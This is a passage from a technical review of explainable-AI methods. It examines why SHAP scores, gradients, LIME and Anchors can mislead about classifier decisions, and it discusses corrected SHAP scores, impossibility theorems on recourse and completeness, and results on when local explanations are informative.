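| all | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One then notes how much the average moves when feature i joins each set that lacks it, and adds up the weighted movements. The weight of a set is, as Sarpong and Commey explain, the probability that exactly its members come before feature i in a random order. With three features, this is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each single feature and 1/3 for the pair. The score of feature 1 in the first tree is

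1/3 · (1 − 17/12) + 1/6 · (1 − 5/3) + 1/6 · (1 − 1/2) + 1/3 · (1 − 1/2) = −5/36 − 4/36 + 3/36 + 6/36 = 0

The same calculation gives the remaining scores:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Sum | Prediction minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tree | 0 | 0.083 | −0.5 | −0.417 | 1 − 17/12 = −0.417 |
| Second tree | 0.278 | 0.028 | −0.222 | 0.083 | 1 − 11/12 = 0.083 |

Both rows add up as they should, so the arithmetic is correct. But in the first tree, the only feature that decides whether the prediction is 1 gets a score of 0, while the other two get nonzero scores. In the second tree, feature 1 has the highest score.

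The zero arises because increases and decreases in the expected prediction cancel when averaged over all orders. If nothing is known about the student, learning that they are in the honours programme lowers the expected prediction from 1.42 to 1, because it rules out the 4s and 7s. If the field is already fixed at sciences, the same information raises the expected prediction from 0.5 to 1.

### Distant inputs and the population

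The nearest input with a different label is (0, 1, 2), which differs only in feature 1 and gets a 0 in both trees. The trees disagree only about (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1), which differ from the case in two and three features. If these two inputs have the predictions p and q, the article's general formula reduces to

score of feature 1 = 1/2 − (2p + q)/36

The score is 0 with p = 7 and q = 4, and 0.278 with p = 3 and q = 2. As the predictions grow larger, the score falls below zero without limit, even though nothing about this student's nearest boundary changes.

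The averaging favours nearby inputs. In the full formula, the prediction for the nearest input, (0, 1, 2), has a weight of 19/72, and the prediction for the most distant, (0, 0, 1), has 2/72. But a large enough output can make up for a small weight. The inputs are also typically farther away when there are more features. With 30 independent yes/no features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, an input in the calculation differs from the case in seven or eight features on average.

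The scores also depend on the assumed population. Suppose only a tenth of students study arts, instead of a third, and nothing else changes. In the first tree, feature 1's score rises from 0 to 0.35 and feature 3's shrinks from −0.5 to −0.15. Feature 1 moves from the bottom of the ranking to the top, even though the classifier, the student and the nearest boundary are the same.

If features are correlated, Shapley values also depend on which inputs are averaged over. The observational version averages over people who share the fixed values, while the interventional version draws the other features regardless of the fixed ones. Suppose that a classifier's output is a, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that b always equals a. At the input (1, 1), the observational version gives each feature 1/4, because knowing either one determines the output. The interventional version gives 1/2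 to a and 0 to b, but it relies on inputs such as (1, 0), which never occur. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), the observational averages are generally hard to estimate, and the SHAP software uses the interventional version by default.

### Class names treated as quantities

The tree example depends on treating the class numbers as quantities. If they were only names, the two trees would be the same classifier, with the names 4 and 7 changed to 2 and 3. An explanation that changes when someone renames a class is worthless, but the fault would then be in averaging the names. Running SHAP on whether the class is 1 avoids this. The last column of the first table then gives scores of (0.5, 0, 0) for both trees, which is what the critics want.

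Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, tested this repair on six decision trees from earlier work. They compared scores from the ordinary SHAP software with scores from a modified version that measures only whether the class stays the same. The ordinary version ranked a feature irrelevant to the class above a relevant one in 43 of 112 cases, and the modified version did so in none.

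In the college story, however, the numbers are quantities, so averaging them is legitimate. The first tree predicts 1.42 activities for the average student and 1 for this one, and SHAP divides the difference of −0.42 among the features. The score of 0 for feature 1 is then a correct net contribution, but it would mislead someone who took it to mean that honours status didn't matter.

Cancellation can even make every score 0. *Dimensions of Power* (2026), a comparison of indices for dividing credit, gives an example with three players in which the sets {1} and {2, 3} have value 1 and every other set has value 0. All three players get a Shapley value of 0, although a set's value depends on which players are in it.

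The problem can also occur without discrete classes. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describe a family of continuous functions of two features, with a parameter α. At the input (1, 1), the output is 1, and changing only feature 2 leaves it at 1. Yet feature 1 has a Shapley value of 0 and feature 2 has a Shapley value of α. This matters for classifiers because people often apply SHAP to a continuous class score instead of the label.

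### All Boolean functions of four features

With only two classes, coded as 0 and 1, checking whether the class stays the same gives either the original output or 1 minus that output, so the repair can change only the signs of the Shapley values. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, an earlier version of the magazine article, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) examined every two-class classifier with four yes/no features, excluding the two that always give the same label. There are 65,534 such classifiers, each with 16 possible inputs, for a total of 1,048,544 cases.

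In every case, they computed the exact SHAP scores and determined which features are *relevant*. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, which is a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the label. They then counted several kinds of disagreement, which they call issues. The magazine article adds an eighth, I8, which describes the first decision tree.

| Issue | Definition | Functions affected | Issues per 100 cases |
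|---|---|---|---|
| I1 | An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% | 74.6 |
| I2 | An irrelevant feature has a larger score than a relevant one, ignoring signs | 61.72% | 10.0 |
| I3 | A relevant feature has a score of 0 | 11.90% | 4.1 |
| I4 | I1 and I3 occur in the same case | 3.96% | 0.5 |
| I5 | An irrelevant feature has the largest score of all, ignoring signs | 1.90% | 0.2 |
| I6 | An irrelevant and a relevant feature have non-zero scores with the same sign | 55.03% | 10.5 |
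| I7 | I2 occurs between features whose scores have the same sign | 11.65% | 1.1 |
| I8 | Every relevant feature scores 0 and every irrelevant one does not | 0% | 0 |

The critics emphasize the percentage of functions affected, which makes the problem look more common than it is for a single prediction, because a function counts as affected if an issue occurs at any of its 16 inputs. I2 affects 62% of functions but occurs only about ten times per hundred cases. I1 is widespread even when counted per case, but it is the least harmful, since a small non-zero score for an irrelevant feature need not change the ranking. I2 and I5 are more serious because people use SHAP mainly to rank features.

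An example of I5 is a decision tree that gives the label 1 only if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1. At the input (0, 0, 0, 0), the label is 0, and changing any one of features 2, 3 and 4 flips it, so the input is as close to the boundary as possible in three directions. Feature 1 is irrelevant, because changing it while the others stay fixed leaves the label at 0. Yet its SHAP score is 0.172, while the other features each score −0.120. Someone who tried to change the decision by changing the top-scoring feature would pick the only one that can't change it alone.

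Feature 1 probably still matters in some way, though. Changing it can't flip the label here, but its value affects how close the boundary is. If it were 1, flipping the label would take two changes instead of one. The SHAP score partly reflects this, since the label can be 1 only when feature 1 is 0.

Random Boolean functions are not much like trained classifiers, so *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) also tests decision trees trained on six benchmark datasets with six to ten yes/no features. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in 3% to 59% of cases, depending on the dataset, and in more than half the cases for three of the datasets. In one dataset, at least two of the three top-ranked features were irrelevant in 26% of cases. The paper found no relevant feature with a score of 0. The datasets are artificial logical tasks, such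 as parity, in which the effect of one feature depends heavily on the others, so these rates may not carry over to credit or medical data.

Later work extended the evidence beyond small examples. *Explainability is Not a Game* cites *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) for a proof that arbitrarily many Boolean classifiers have issues I1 to I7. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports such issues in publicly available classifiers. These results show that the examples are not isolated, but they don't establish how often SHAP misranks features in the large models for which people most want explanations. Exact scores for those models are usually impractical to compute.

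### What a score of zero should mean

The critics hold that a feature should score 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. Once the features in an abductive explanation are fixed, an irrelevant feature can take any value without changing the label, so they see no reason to mention it. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* defends this definition by noting that researchers in logic have used it since the 1990s. The critics also cite what proponents of SHAP promised. Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who applied Shapley values to classifiers in 2010, wrote that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of 0.

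Whether SHAP breaks that promise depends on the meaning of "influence". The null player axiom behind it requires a score of 0 only for a feature that never changes the average, whichever other features are fixed. Fixing feature 3 alone in the first tree lowers the average from 17/12 to 1/2, so its non-zero score is consistent with the axiom. *Null importance* (2026) points out that the converse of the axiom doesn't hold, because a feature that sometimes changes the average can still score 0, as feature 1 does.

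The best defence of SHAP is that its scores and abductive explanations describe different things, so they can disagree without either being wrong. SHAP scores describe how a case came to differ from a population, whereas an abductive explanation describes which feature values are enough to keep the label. SHAP is therefore of some use to a bank that wants to know why its model rates one applicant below the average, but not to an applicant who has just missed the threshold and wants to know what would reverse the decision, unless the classifier is simple enough for both questions to have the same answer.

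This defence works only if people read the scores that way, and the usual phrase "feature importance" makes that less likely. A weaker defence is that SHAP has been successful. The 2026 overview by Létoffé and colleagues quotes researchers who acknowledge SHAP's limitations but point to its "demonstrated effectiveness", its role in discoveries published in leading journals and more than 34,000 citations of Lundberg and Lee's paper. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity can't establish rigour, and that researchers should reassess the most significant conclusions based on the method. That reply is fair, but a discovery that other experiments have confirmed doesn't depend on the explanation that suggested it.

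### The charge that popular methods lack rigour

*Explainability is Not a Game* makes the broader complaint that the most popular methods of explanation, including LIME and SHAP, offer "no guarantees of rigor". The SHAP formula is exact, and Lundberg and Lee derived it from explicit conditions, but the critics use "rigour" to mean a logical link between the explanation and the label. The SHAP scores and the prediction for the student in the first tree are enough to recover the average prediction, but not to tell which features would keep the prediction at 1 or which would change it. An impossibility theorem establishes such limits more generally for attribution methods that are complete and linear, as SHAP is.

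Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, reports a direct test of the charge for Anchors, a method from the inventors of LIME. Anchors returns a set of features whose values are supposed to guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. For boosted trees, which are classifiers that add up the outputs of many small trees, software can search for a counterexample, meaning an input with the same values for the chosen features but a different label. The search found one for 3% of explanations on a lending dataset, about 80% on census data, 84% on criminal justice data, and more than 99% on two other datasets. Marques-Silva mentions similar results for LIME and SHAP when one reads their top features as such a set.

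These tests are severe. Anchors is designed for high precision, not certainty, so one exception among thousands of inputs need not make an explanation useless. The search also allowed every combination of values, including ones that no real person could have. Marques-Silva acknowledges this and notes that later work, which excluded some impossible combinations, found fewer failures on average. The results still prove that people should not treat such a set of features as a guarantee, although the method's description encourages them to.

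### The software and the exact scores

The scores so far have been exact, but in practice the SHAP software usually estimates them from samples, because the number of sets doubles with every added feature. Huang and Marques-Silva compared its output with exact scores on the decision trees from the six benchmark datasets. They gave the software uniformly distributed samples so that both calculations would use the same population. The software ranked the features in exactly the right order in 113 of 3,200 cases, or 3.5%. More than four pairs of features were in the wrong order in about 71% of cases, and more than eight pairs in about 30%.

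*Explainability is Not a Game* describes this as close to no correlation, which overstates the result. Getting ten features in exactly the right order is difficult, and one swapped pair counts as a failure. Ten features form 45 pairs, and a random order would get about 22 of them wrong if no scores were tied. In the two datasets with ten features, the software never got more than 16 wrong. Its ranking therefore seems loosely related to the exact one, although ties could account for some of the agreement. The agreement is still poor for such small classifiers, so a surprising ranking may come from the estimation and not from the definition of SHAP.

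### Corrected scores

In their 2024 paper, Létoffé and colleagues no longer blame the Shapley value itself. They attribute the misleading scores entirely to the quantity that it divides, which is the average output. *The Explanation Game* (2025) takes the same view. The proposed replacement is a function of the fixed set S:

v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the label, and 0 otherwise

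The rest of the formula stays the same. If we fix the features in random order, a feature's corrected score is the probability that fixing it makes the label certain.

For both decision trees, fixing feature 1 is necessary and sufficient to guarantee the label, so the corrected scores are (1, 0, 0). For the Boolean tree with the input (0, 0, 0, 0), features 2, 3 and 4 must all be fixed, so each scores 1/3 and feature 1 scores 0. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* gives a third example, a classifier that returns the value of feature 2 if feature 1 is 1, and the value of feature 3 otherwise. At the input (1, 1, 1), the label is 1, and fixing either features 1 and 2 or features 2 and 3 guarantees it. The ordinary SHAP scores are (0, 3/8, 1/8), which give feature 1 no importance. The corrected scores are (1/6, 2/3, 1/6).

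Létoffé and colleagues prove that a corrected score is never negative and is 0 exactly when the feature is irrelevant. The score also doesn't depend on the numbers used to label the classes. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) develops more scores of this type, some based on the Banzhaf index, which gives every set of features the same weight. One requirement is that a feature score at least as high as another if it appears in every abductive explanation that contains the other.

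However, the corrected scores leave out information that ordinary SHAP scores contain. They have no signs, so they don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the classifier's score. They also don't account for how likely an exception is, so a single bizarre input can prevent a set of features from counting as a guarantee. And they don't measure closeness to the boundary. For example, if the classifier's score is 2a + b − 3 and both features range from 0 to 2, fixing either feature alone at its value in (1.2, 0.8) leaves both labels possible, so the corrected scores are (1/2, 1/2). They are the same at (1.4, 1.4), which is six times as far from the boundary.

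Corrected scores are also harder to compute. Fast algorithms exist for ordinary SHAP scores on certain Boolean circuits, a class that includes yes/no decision trees. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing corrected scores is NP-hard for this class in general, so no fast method exists unless the widely held conjecture that P ≠ NP is false. Huang and Marques-Silva anticipated this obstacle in 2023. Computing a score that is 0 only for irrelevant features would also identify the relevant ones, which is already known to be hard for such circuits.

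The current software, nuSHAP, estimates the corrected scores by sampling random feature orders. Marques-Silva presented it in July 2026 in an invited talk, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. For complex models, nuSHAP uses only a finite sample of inputs to check whether fixing some features guarantees the label, so the guarantee may fail outside the sample. If the sample is the training data and a feature has a different value for every person, fixing that feature leaves only the person in question, so the feature seems to guarantee the label whatever the classifier does.

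In their 2026 overview, Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP with the SHAP software on eleven datasets and five types of classifier, using the same samples for both. They scored the agreement between the two tools' top five features from 0 to 1, giving more weight to higher ranks. The average agreement ranged from 0.84 for iris flowers to 0 for images of handwritten digits. For data on adult incomes, it was 0.37, or 0.31 when they ignored the signs of the SHAP scores. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation, which fits the results for the images but not for the irises. The irises have only four features, though, so both lists must contain the same ones and can differ only in order. On the images, nuSHAP was faster, averaging 49 seconds per explanation compared with 281 for SHAP.

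## Limits proved for attribution methods

Changing the quantity that SHAP divides repairs some of its faults, but several research groups have proved that no method of a given kind can meet certain combinations of requirements unless the classifier is simple. The proofs assume exact attributions, so more samples or faster computers would not change the results.

### Recourse and continuity

Refused applicants need an attribution that points to a change that would get them accepted. It also seems fair to give nearly identical applicants nearly identical explanations. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that for some classifiers no attribution method can do both.

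They treat the attribution φ(x) as a direction in which the person at x might move. The person can cover at most a distance δ, and there may be features that they cannot change. Let T(x) be the set of inputs within reach that would satisfy them, such as those with the positive label. A method is *recourse sensitive* if, at every x where T(x) is not empty,

φ(x) = α(y − x) for some α > 0 and some y in T(x)

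The attribution must point straight at a satisfactory input that the person can reach, but it doesn't matter which one or how long the attribution is. If the person can't reach any satisfactory input, the attribution can be anything. This requirement is easy to meet on its own, because the step from x to the nearest satisfactory input always qualifies. The fairness requirement is also mild. φ only has to be continuous, so the attribution can change quickly from one person to the next but can't jump.

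Suppose a classifier has the score x² − 1 and accepts anyone with a score of 0 or more, and a person can change x by at most 1. The refused applicants are those between −1 and 1. Someone at −0.1 can reach −1 with a step of 0.9 but would need a step of 1.1 to reach 1, so their attribution must be negative to point towards acceptance. The same is true of every refused applicant to the left of 0, while those to the right need a positive attribution. A continuous attribution must therefore be zero at 0. But a person at 0 can reach both −1 and 1, so their attribution must be either positive or negative, which is a contradiction.

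The conflict depends on how far applicants can move. If the limit is 0.9, applicants between −0.1 and 0.1 cannot cross the boundary, and the ordinary gradient, 2x, gives the correct direction for everyone else. If the limit is 2 or more, every refused applicant can reach −1, so an attribution that always points left is both continuous and correct. If the limit is at least 1 but less than 2, no attribution is both continuous and correct.

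In this example, the problem arises at the refused input farthest from the boundary. The theorem concerns the shape of boundaries more than closeness to them. An attribution that points to the nearest crossing jumps wherever two crossings are equally near, which happens close to the boundary only if the boundary bends sharply or two stretches of it lie close together. Below the crests of the wavy boundary discussed earlier, which have a curvature of 40, the attribution jumps at any depth greater than 1/40, or 0.025.

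The general theorem covers any limit δ > 0 and any aim that depends only on the score before and after the move, such as getting the positive label or raising the score by a given amount. It assumes that some change of score would satisfy the person, that staying at the same score would not, and that the person may move along some straight line longer than δ. Under these conditions, there is a continuous score for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and continuous. The proof uses a trough-shaped score with a flat, unsatisfactory bottom 1.5δ wide and a satisfactory level on either side. People near the left edge can get out only to the left and people near the right edge only to the right, so a continuous attribution must be zero somewhere between them, even though people there can also get out. With several features, the score has this shape along the permitted line.

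### Counterexamples for four methods

SmoothGrad is always continuous, so it must fail to give recourse for some classifiers. Fokkema and colleagues give the example of a person who wants to raise a score of x². SmoothGrad returns 2x however much noise it adds, so at x = 0 it returns zero, even though a step in either direction would raise the score.

The example for integrated gradients uses the score exp(−x²), the baseline 0 and a person who wants to lower the score. The attribution is exp(−x²) − 1, which is negative everywhere except at 0. At x = 1.5 it is −0.89, which means "left" if read as a direction. But a step of 1 to the left would raise the score from 0.11 to 0.78, while a step of 1 to the right would lower it to 0.002. The minus sign is wrong only as advice about which way to move, since the score is indeed lower at 1.5 than at the baseline.

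One test of LIME, SHAP and gradient methods uses a made-up website that accepts a profile picture if the person stands out from the background. The score is the squared difference between the average brightness of the person and that of the background, and the threshold corresponds to a difference of about 77 grey levels. For one rejected picture, the gradient methods and LIME with automatically chosen image regions indicated a change that would help, while SHAP and LIME with hand-drawn regions did not. For another, every method failed. The gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and automatic LIME gave every pixel zero, and SHAP gave every pixel a tiny negative value. LIME with hand-drawn regions gave every pixel a large positive value, but brightening the whole picture evenly does not change the contrast.

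The second picture works the same way as the x² example. The gradient is proportional to the difference in brightness, so it is zero when there is no difference, even though either lightening or darkening the background would create one.

### Ways around the conflict

A classifier avoids the conflict if its accepted region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two accepted inputs stays inside the region. Each refused input then has exactly one nearest accepted input, which changes continuously as the refused input changes, so pointing to it meets both requirements. Linear classifiers qualify, as does a classifier that accepts everything inside a circle. One that accepts everything outside a circle does not, because an input at the centre has equally near accepted inputs in every direction.

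Fokkema and colleagues also determined exactly which classifiers cause the conflict when people can change only one feature. Roughly, a classifier avoids the conflict only if the inputs for which an allowed change gives the desired outcome can be sorted into groups, one for each feature and direction, so that no group touches another. In the x² − 1 example, the "left" and "right" groups have a gap between them if the limit on changes is 0.9, but touch at 0 if it is 1. The researchers expect groups to touch in most models in practical use, including decision trees, neural networks and linear models with an added quadratic term.

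The jumps can be a problem even though exact ties between two nearest crossings are rare. Everyone close to a tie has a near neighbour who gets very different advice, and in extreme cases everyone could be close to a tie.

A more promising remedy is to give several attributions at once. If people in the x² − 1 example can move up to 1.5, the explanation would give both directions to those between −0.5 and 0.5 and one direction to everyone else. A person at −0.51 would get "left", and a person at −0.49 would get both "left" and "right", because the boundary at 1 is now within reach. The advice gains an option but doesn't reverse, which is another reason to offer several counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues recommend. Fokkema and colleagues suggest such sets only as a direction for research, and the explanation would no longer be a single number per feature.

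If only one attribution can be provided, they would give up continuity rather than recourse. That seems right for a refused applicant, who gains nothing from consistent advice that doesn't work.

### Complete and linear attributions

The recourse theorem leaves open that an attribution could be right for nearly everyone. For SHAP and integrated gradients there is a result that applies at every input, in Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2024. It covers all methods with two properties:

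- *Completeness*: the attributions add up to the score at x minus the average score over the baseline inputs.
- *Linearity*: if the score is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

Integrated gradients and the usual, interventional version of SHAP have both properties, while gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME do not. When the score is such a sum, any method with both properties must give each feature an attribution equal to its function's value at x minus that function's average over the baseline. That average can depend heavily on inputs far from x.

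A classifier with one feature, a, is enough to show the consequence. Suppose a is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the classifier's score at the input a = 0.5 is 0.05. The SHAP score of a is then 0.05 minus the classifier's average score. The table lists six possible classifiers. The graph of each one's score is a straight line up to a = 0.6 and may bend there.

| Score up to a = 0.6 | Slope beyond 0.6 | Average score | SHAP score | Nearest boundary |
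|---|---|---|---|---|
| a − 0.45 | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.45 |
| a − 0.45 | −11.5 | −0.95 | 1 | 0.45 |
| a − 0.45 | 13.5 | 1.05 | −1 | 0.45 |
| 0.55 − a | −1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 0.55 − a | −13.5 | −0.95 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 0.55 − a | 11.5 | 1.05 | −1 | 0.55 |

Lowering feature *a* by 0.05 brings the input to the boundary for half of these classifiers, and raising it by the same amount does so for the other half. Classifiers in either half can give *a* a SHAP score of 1, 0 or −1, and other slopes could produce any other score. Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both.

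From this they derive a theorem about every possible way of reading an attribution. Suppose that a user wants to decide between two hypotheses about how the score responds when one feature moves by up to δ, for example that it rises or that it falls. A test is any rule that takes the attributions and returns a probability of rejecting the first hypothesis. Its specificity is the lowest probability of keeping the first hypothesis among all models for which it is true. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability of rejecting it among all models for which the second hypothesis is true. For any complete and linear method,

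specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The sensitivity and specificity of any test based on these attributions have guaranteed values that sum to at most 1. The proof takes one rising and one falling model with the same attributions. The test must reject with the same probability p for both, so its specificity is at most 1 − p and its sensitivity is at most p. Flipping a coin without looking at the model gives a sum of exactly 1, so no such test has a better guarantee than guessing.

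The theorem requires at least part of the baseline to lie outside the neighbourhood. One training example outside it is enough, and so is the black image that people often use for integrated gradients. The theorem also requires the set of possible models to include those that behave as hypothesised near the input and continue piecewise linearly elsewhere. Moderately sized ReLU networks can represent such functions.

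The result undermines the common practice of taking a Shapley value near zero to mean, without further knowledge about the model, that a feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer drug trials by Ruishan Liu and colleagues, who took values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of how a treatment affects survival.

### Small neighbourhoods and nearby baselines

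Asking only about very small changes does not make SHAP reliable, because the bends that determine the attribution can lie outside the neighbourhood, and a smaller neighbourhood leaves more room for them there. The six classifiers in the table could just as well bend at 0.51 as at 0.6.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes, a test based on the gradient can tell with certainty whether the score is sensitive to a feature, because the gradient depends only on the model's behavior in the immediate surroundings of the input. SHAP and integrated gradients may still do no better than guessing, even for changes that small. However, the proof takes the size of "small enough" from the definition of the derivative, so that size depends on the model and can't be determined from the gradient.

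The theorem applies equally to inputs near a decision boundary and inputs deep inside a class. It matters near a boundary because the two hypotheses can be "raising this feature flips the label" and "lowering this feature flips the label", as in the table. The theorem does not cover baselines within the neighbourhood, such as the nearby boundary point that Wang and colleagues use in their version of integrated gradients.

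### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on suitable inputs. They analyse the question of whether the score stays at 0 or reaches at least ε when a feature increases by up to δ. If the score changes by at most L per unit, it cannot have a very narrow spike. A score that reaches ε is then non-zero over a stretch about 2ε/L wide, and a random query hits this stretch with a probability of 2ε/(Lδ). The test raises no false alarms, and after n queries its sensitivity is

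1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, each query has a 40% chance of success, so five queries have a 92% chance of finding the effect. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels where a watermark might be, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that reaching a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries, four times as many as LIME typically uses.

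Direct querying needs the limit L on the model's slope, but SHAP would still be unreliable if it were given L, because the impossibility theorem holds even when only models with limited slopes are allowed. The disadvantage of querying is that the user must state the question beforehand, whereas people often want an attribution because they don't yet know what to ask.

### Informative explanations

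Without starting from a particular question, Günther and colleagues check which functions an explanation excludes beyond those the prediction already excludes. But excluding a few functions is not enough to make an explanation useful. A decision tree's output is constant within each region, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A gradient of zero excludes only trees with a cut exactly at the input, which tells the user practically nothing.

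In the 2025 version of their paper, they therefore call an explanation *informative* only if it reduces the complexity of the set of possible functions, measured by Rademacher complexity. To compute this, one draws n random inputs, labels each +1 or −1 by a coin flip, checks how closely the best function in the set can match the labels, and averages the result over many repetitions. A set that can match any labels contains functions that do anything on new inputs. If the explanation does not reduce the set's ability to match random labels, the user has learned nothing about the classifier's other predictions.

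A November 2026 revision renamed the paper *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* and changed its definition of "informative". An explanation is now informative if it reduces the number of output combinations that the remaining functions can produce on a random sample of inputs. Every explanation that was informative under the old definition still qualifies, and others may too, so the negative results are now stronger.

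As the first example showed, the gradient is as informative as possible for linear functions. It is completely uninformative for "noisy linear" functions, which are linear except for small, smooth wiggles. For instance, adding 0.001 · sin(10,000(1.2 − a)) to the first example's score, 2a + b − 3, changes no score by more than 0.001 and moves the boundary by less than 0.0005. But at the input (1.2, 0.8), the gradient changes from (2, 1) to (−8, 1), which has the wrong sign for a.

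This failure is specific to the raw gradient. Averaging the gradient over noise with a standard deviation of only 0.001 would restore (2, 1) almost exactly. Still, the example shows that a classifier's gradient can be misleading even when the classifier is nearly linear.

### Low curvature

The gradient is uninformative for the set of all differentiable functions and for the set of all polynomials. Limiting the slope is not enough to make it informative, because a function with a limited slope can still change direction abruptly. The gradient becomes informative if the rate at which it changes is also limited, or if the polynomials have limited degrees and coefficients. A guarantee that the gradient is stable around the input is also enough.

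*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* establishes only that local post-hoc explanations carry some information, not how much. One can calculate how much they reveal about the distance to the boundary. At (1.2, 0.8), the score is 0.2 and the gradient has length √5. If the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, then after a step of length r the score differs from the linear prediction by at most βr²/2. The label therefore cannot change as long as √5 · r + βr²/2 is below 0.2. In the direction of steepest descent, the score must have reached 0 once √5 · r − βr²/2 equals 0.2.

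| Limit on the change of the gradient, β | No boundary closer than | A boundary no farther than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 0.089 | 0.089 |
| 1 | 0.088 | 0.091 |
| 10 | 0.076 | 0.124 |
| 100 | 0.045 | no guarantee |
| unknown | no guarantee | no guarantee |

The guarantee of a nearby boundary disappears when β exceeds the squared length of the gradient divided by twice the score (12.5 here). If the score were 0.02 instead of 0.2, β could be as high as 125. If the limit on curvature is known, the gradient is therefore more informative about the boundary when the input is closer to it. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' bound on how far the gradient can differ from the direction of the nearest crossing.

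### SHAP on decision trees

For decision trees of unlimited depth, SHAP scores are no more informative than gradients, even though they draw on a much larger part of the input space. The interventional SHAP scores of x depend on the tree's average output and on its output at inputs that share at least one exact feature value with x. If the features are continuous, a random sample practically never contains such an input. A deep tree can therefore enclose each sampled input in its own tiny region and give it any output without changing the SHAP scores of x.

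The result holds even for sums of single-feature trees, where SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly. That contribution applies only to the feature's current value, and a deep tree may output something different at the next value.

A tree of depth at most K has at most 2ᴷ regions. Once there are enough sampled inputs to occupy all of them, the tree's other outputs can vary little, and the SHAP scores rule out some combinations of outputs. SHAP is then informative, but this may have little practical value. The sum of 100 trees of depth 6 is equivalent to a single tree of depth up to 600. Because this depth is bounded, SHAP is also informative for this classifier under the theorem, but the sample needed to detect this could be astronomically large.

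### Explanations that describe the label

Gradients and SHAP usually explain a classifier's score, but Günther and colleagues also examined two kinds of counterfactual explanation, which concern the label and so bear directly on the boundary. The nearest counterfactual is informative for all the sets of functions they consider, because every closer input must have the same label as the original. A counterfactual that is not known to be the nearest gives the label of only one other point, and is uninformative for deep trees and for continuous functions in general. Most software uses heuristics to search for counterfactuals and returns this weaker kind.

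An Anchors explanation consists of a region around the input and the share of inputs in that region that have the same label as the original input. The explanation is informative for every set of decision trees if this share is 100%, but completely uninformative for trees of unlimited depth if the share is 99%.

The last result shows how strict the definition is. If a region has 99% precision, about 99 in 100 inputs drawn at random from it will have the stated label, which is useful to know for many purposes. The explanation still counts as uninformative because, for any sample of inputs, there is some deep tree with the same precision for which every sampled input is an exception. "Uninformative" therefore means that no conclusion about other inputs is certain. The definition does not cover probable conclusions, which Günther and colleagues leave for future work.

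Collecting more explanations does not help. A method that is uninformative for one input of a complex classifier is provably still uninformative after any finite number of inputs, because a complex enough function can match all of the explanations and still behave in any way elsewhere. It would help if the developer supplied a limit on the classifier's curvature or depth, or evidence that the explanation holds throughout a stated region.

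The 2025 version concluded that local explanations in their current form could hardly be appropriate for audits and high-risk uses, including those where the law requires an explanation. The milder revised version says that uninformative explanations are neither wrong nor useless and may work well for debugging and exploring data, but are a problem where people expect reliability.

### Worst cases and trained models

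These theorems concern the worst case in a very large set of models. Training is unlikely to produce a score whose slope changes from 1 to −11.5 just outside the neighbourhood of interest, or a tree that isolates exactly the inputs someone will later check. Bilodeau and colleagues concede that structure from the data or the learning algorithm might still help attribution methods in practice.

The objection is weak against the recourse theorem, which needs no score function more complex than a quadratic. It is more serious for the other theorems, and Bilodeau and colleagues offer two replies.

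One calculation uses extremely simple models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the baseline average of xⁿ is between 1/2 and 1 and the baseline average of x is 0, the sign of any complete and linear attribution at x = 1 differs from the sign of the slope for more than a quarter of these models. For example, with a = 1, n = 2 and a baseline average of x² of 0.6, the slope at x = 1 is 1, but the attribution is −0.6.

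In this case, the sign is right for about 69.8% of the models, which is only slightly better than always guessing "negative", since the slope is negative for 69.1% of them. A user who knew that the model had this form could calculate a from the size of the attribution and then obtain the slope exactly. The attribution therefore contains the information, as one would expect for such a simple set of models, but users who read it in the usual way lose nearly all of that information.

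They also reply with an experiment on neural networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten networks per dataset and computed attributions for 20 test inputs. They then varied each feature by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether raising it increased the average score more than lowering it did, and whether the score was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted these results barely better than guessing in almost all cases. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME were sometimes much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on the images.

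The results on tabular data are good evidence that the theorem describes a real weakness of SHAP and integrated gradients, because the local methods did better on the same networks. The image results are weaker evidence because Bilodeau and colleagues treated each pixel as a separate feature, whereas people read an attribution map by area. The experiment also measured changes in the score, so it does not show how often an attribution was wrong about a change of label.

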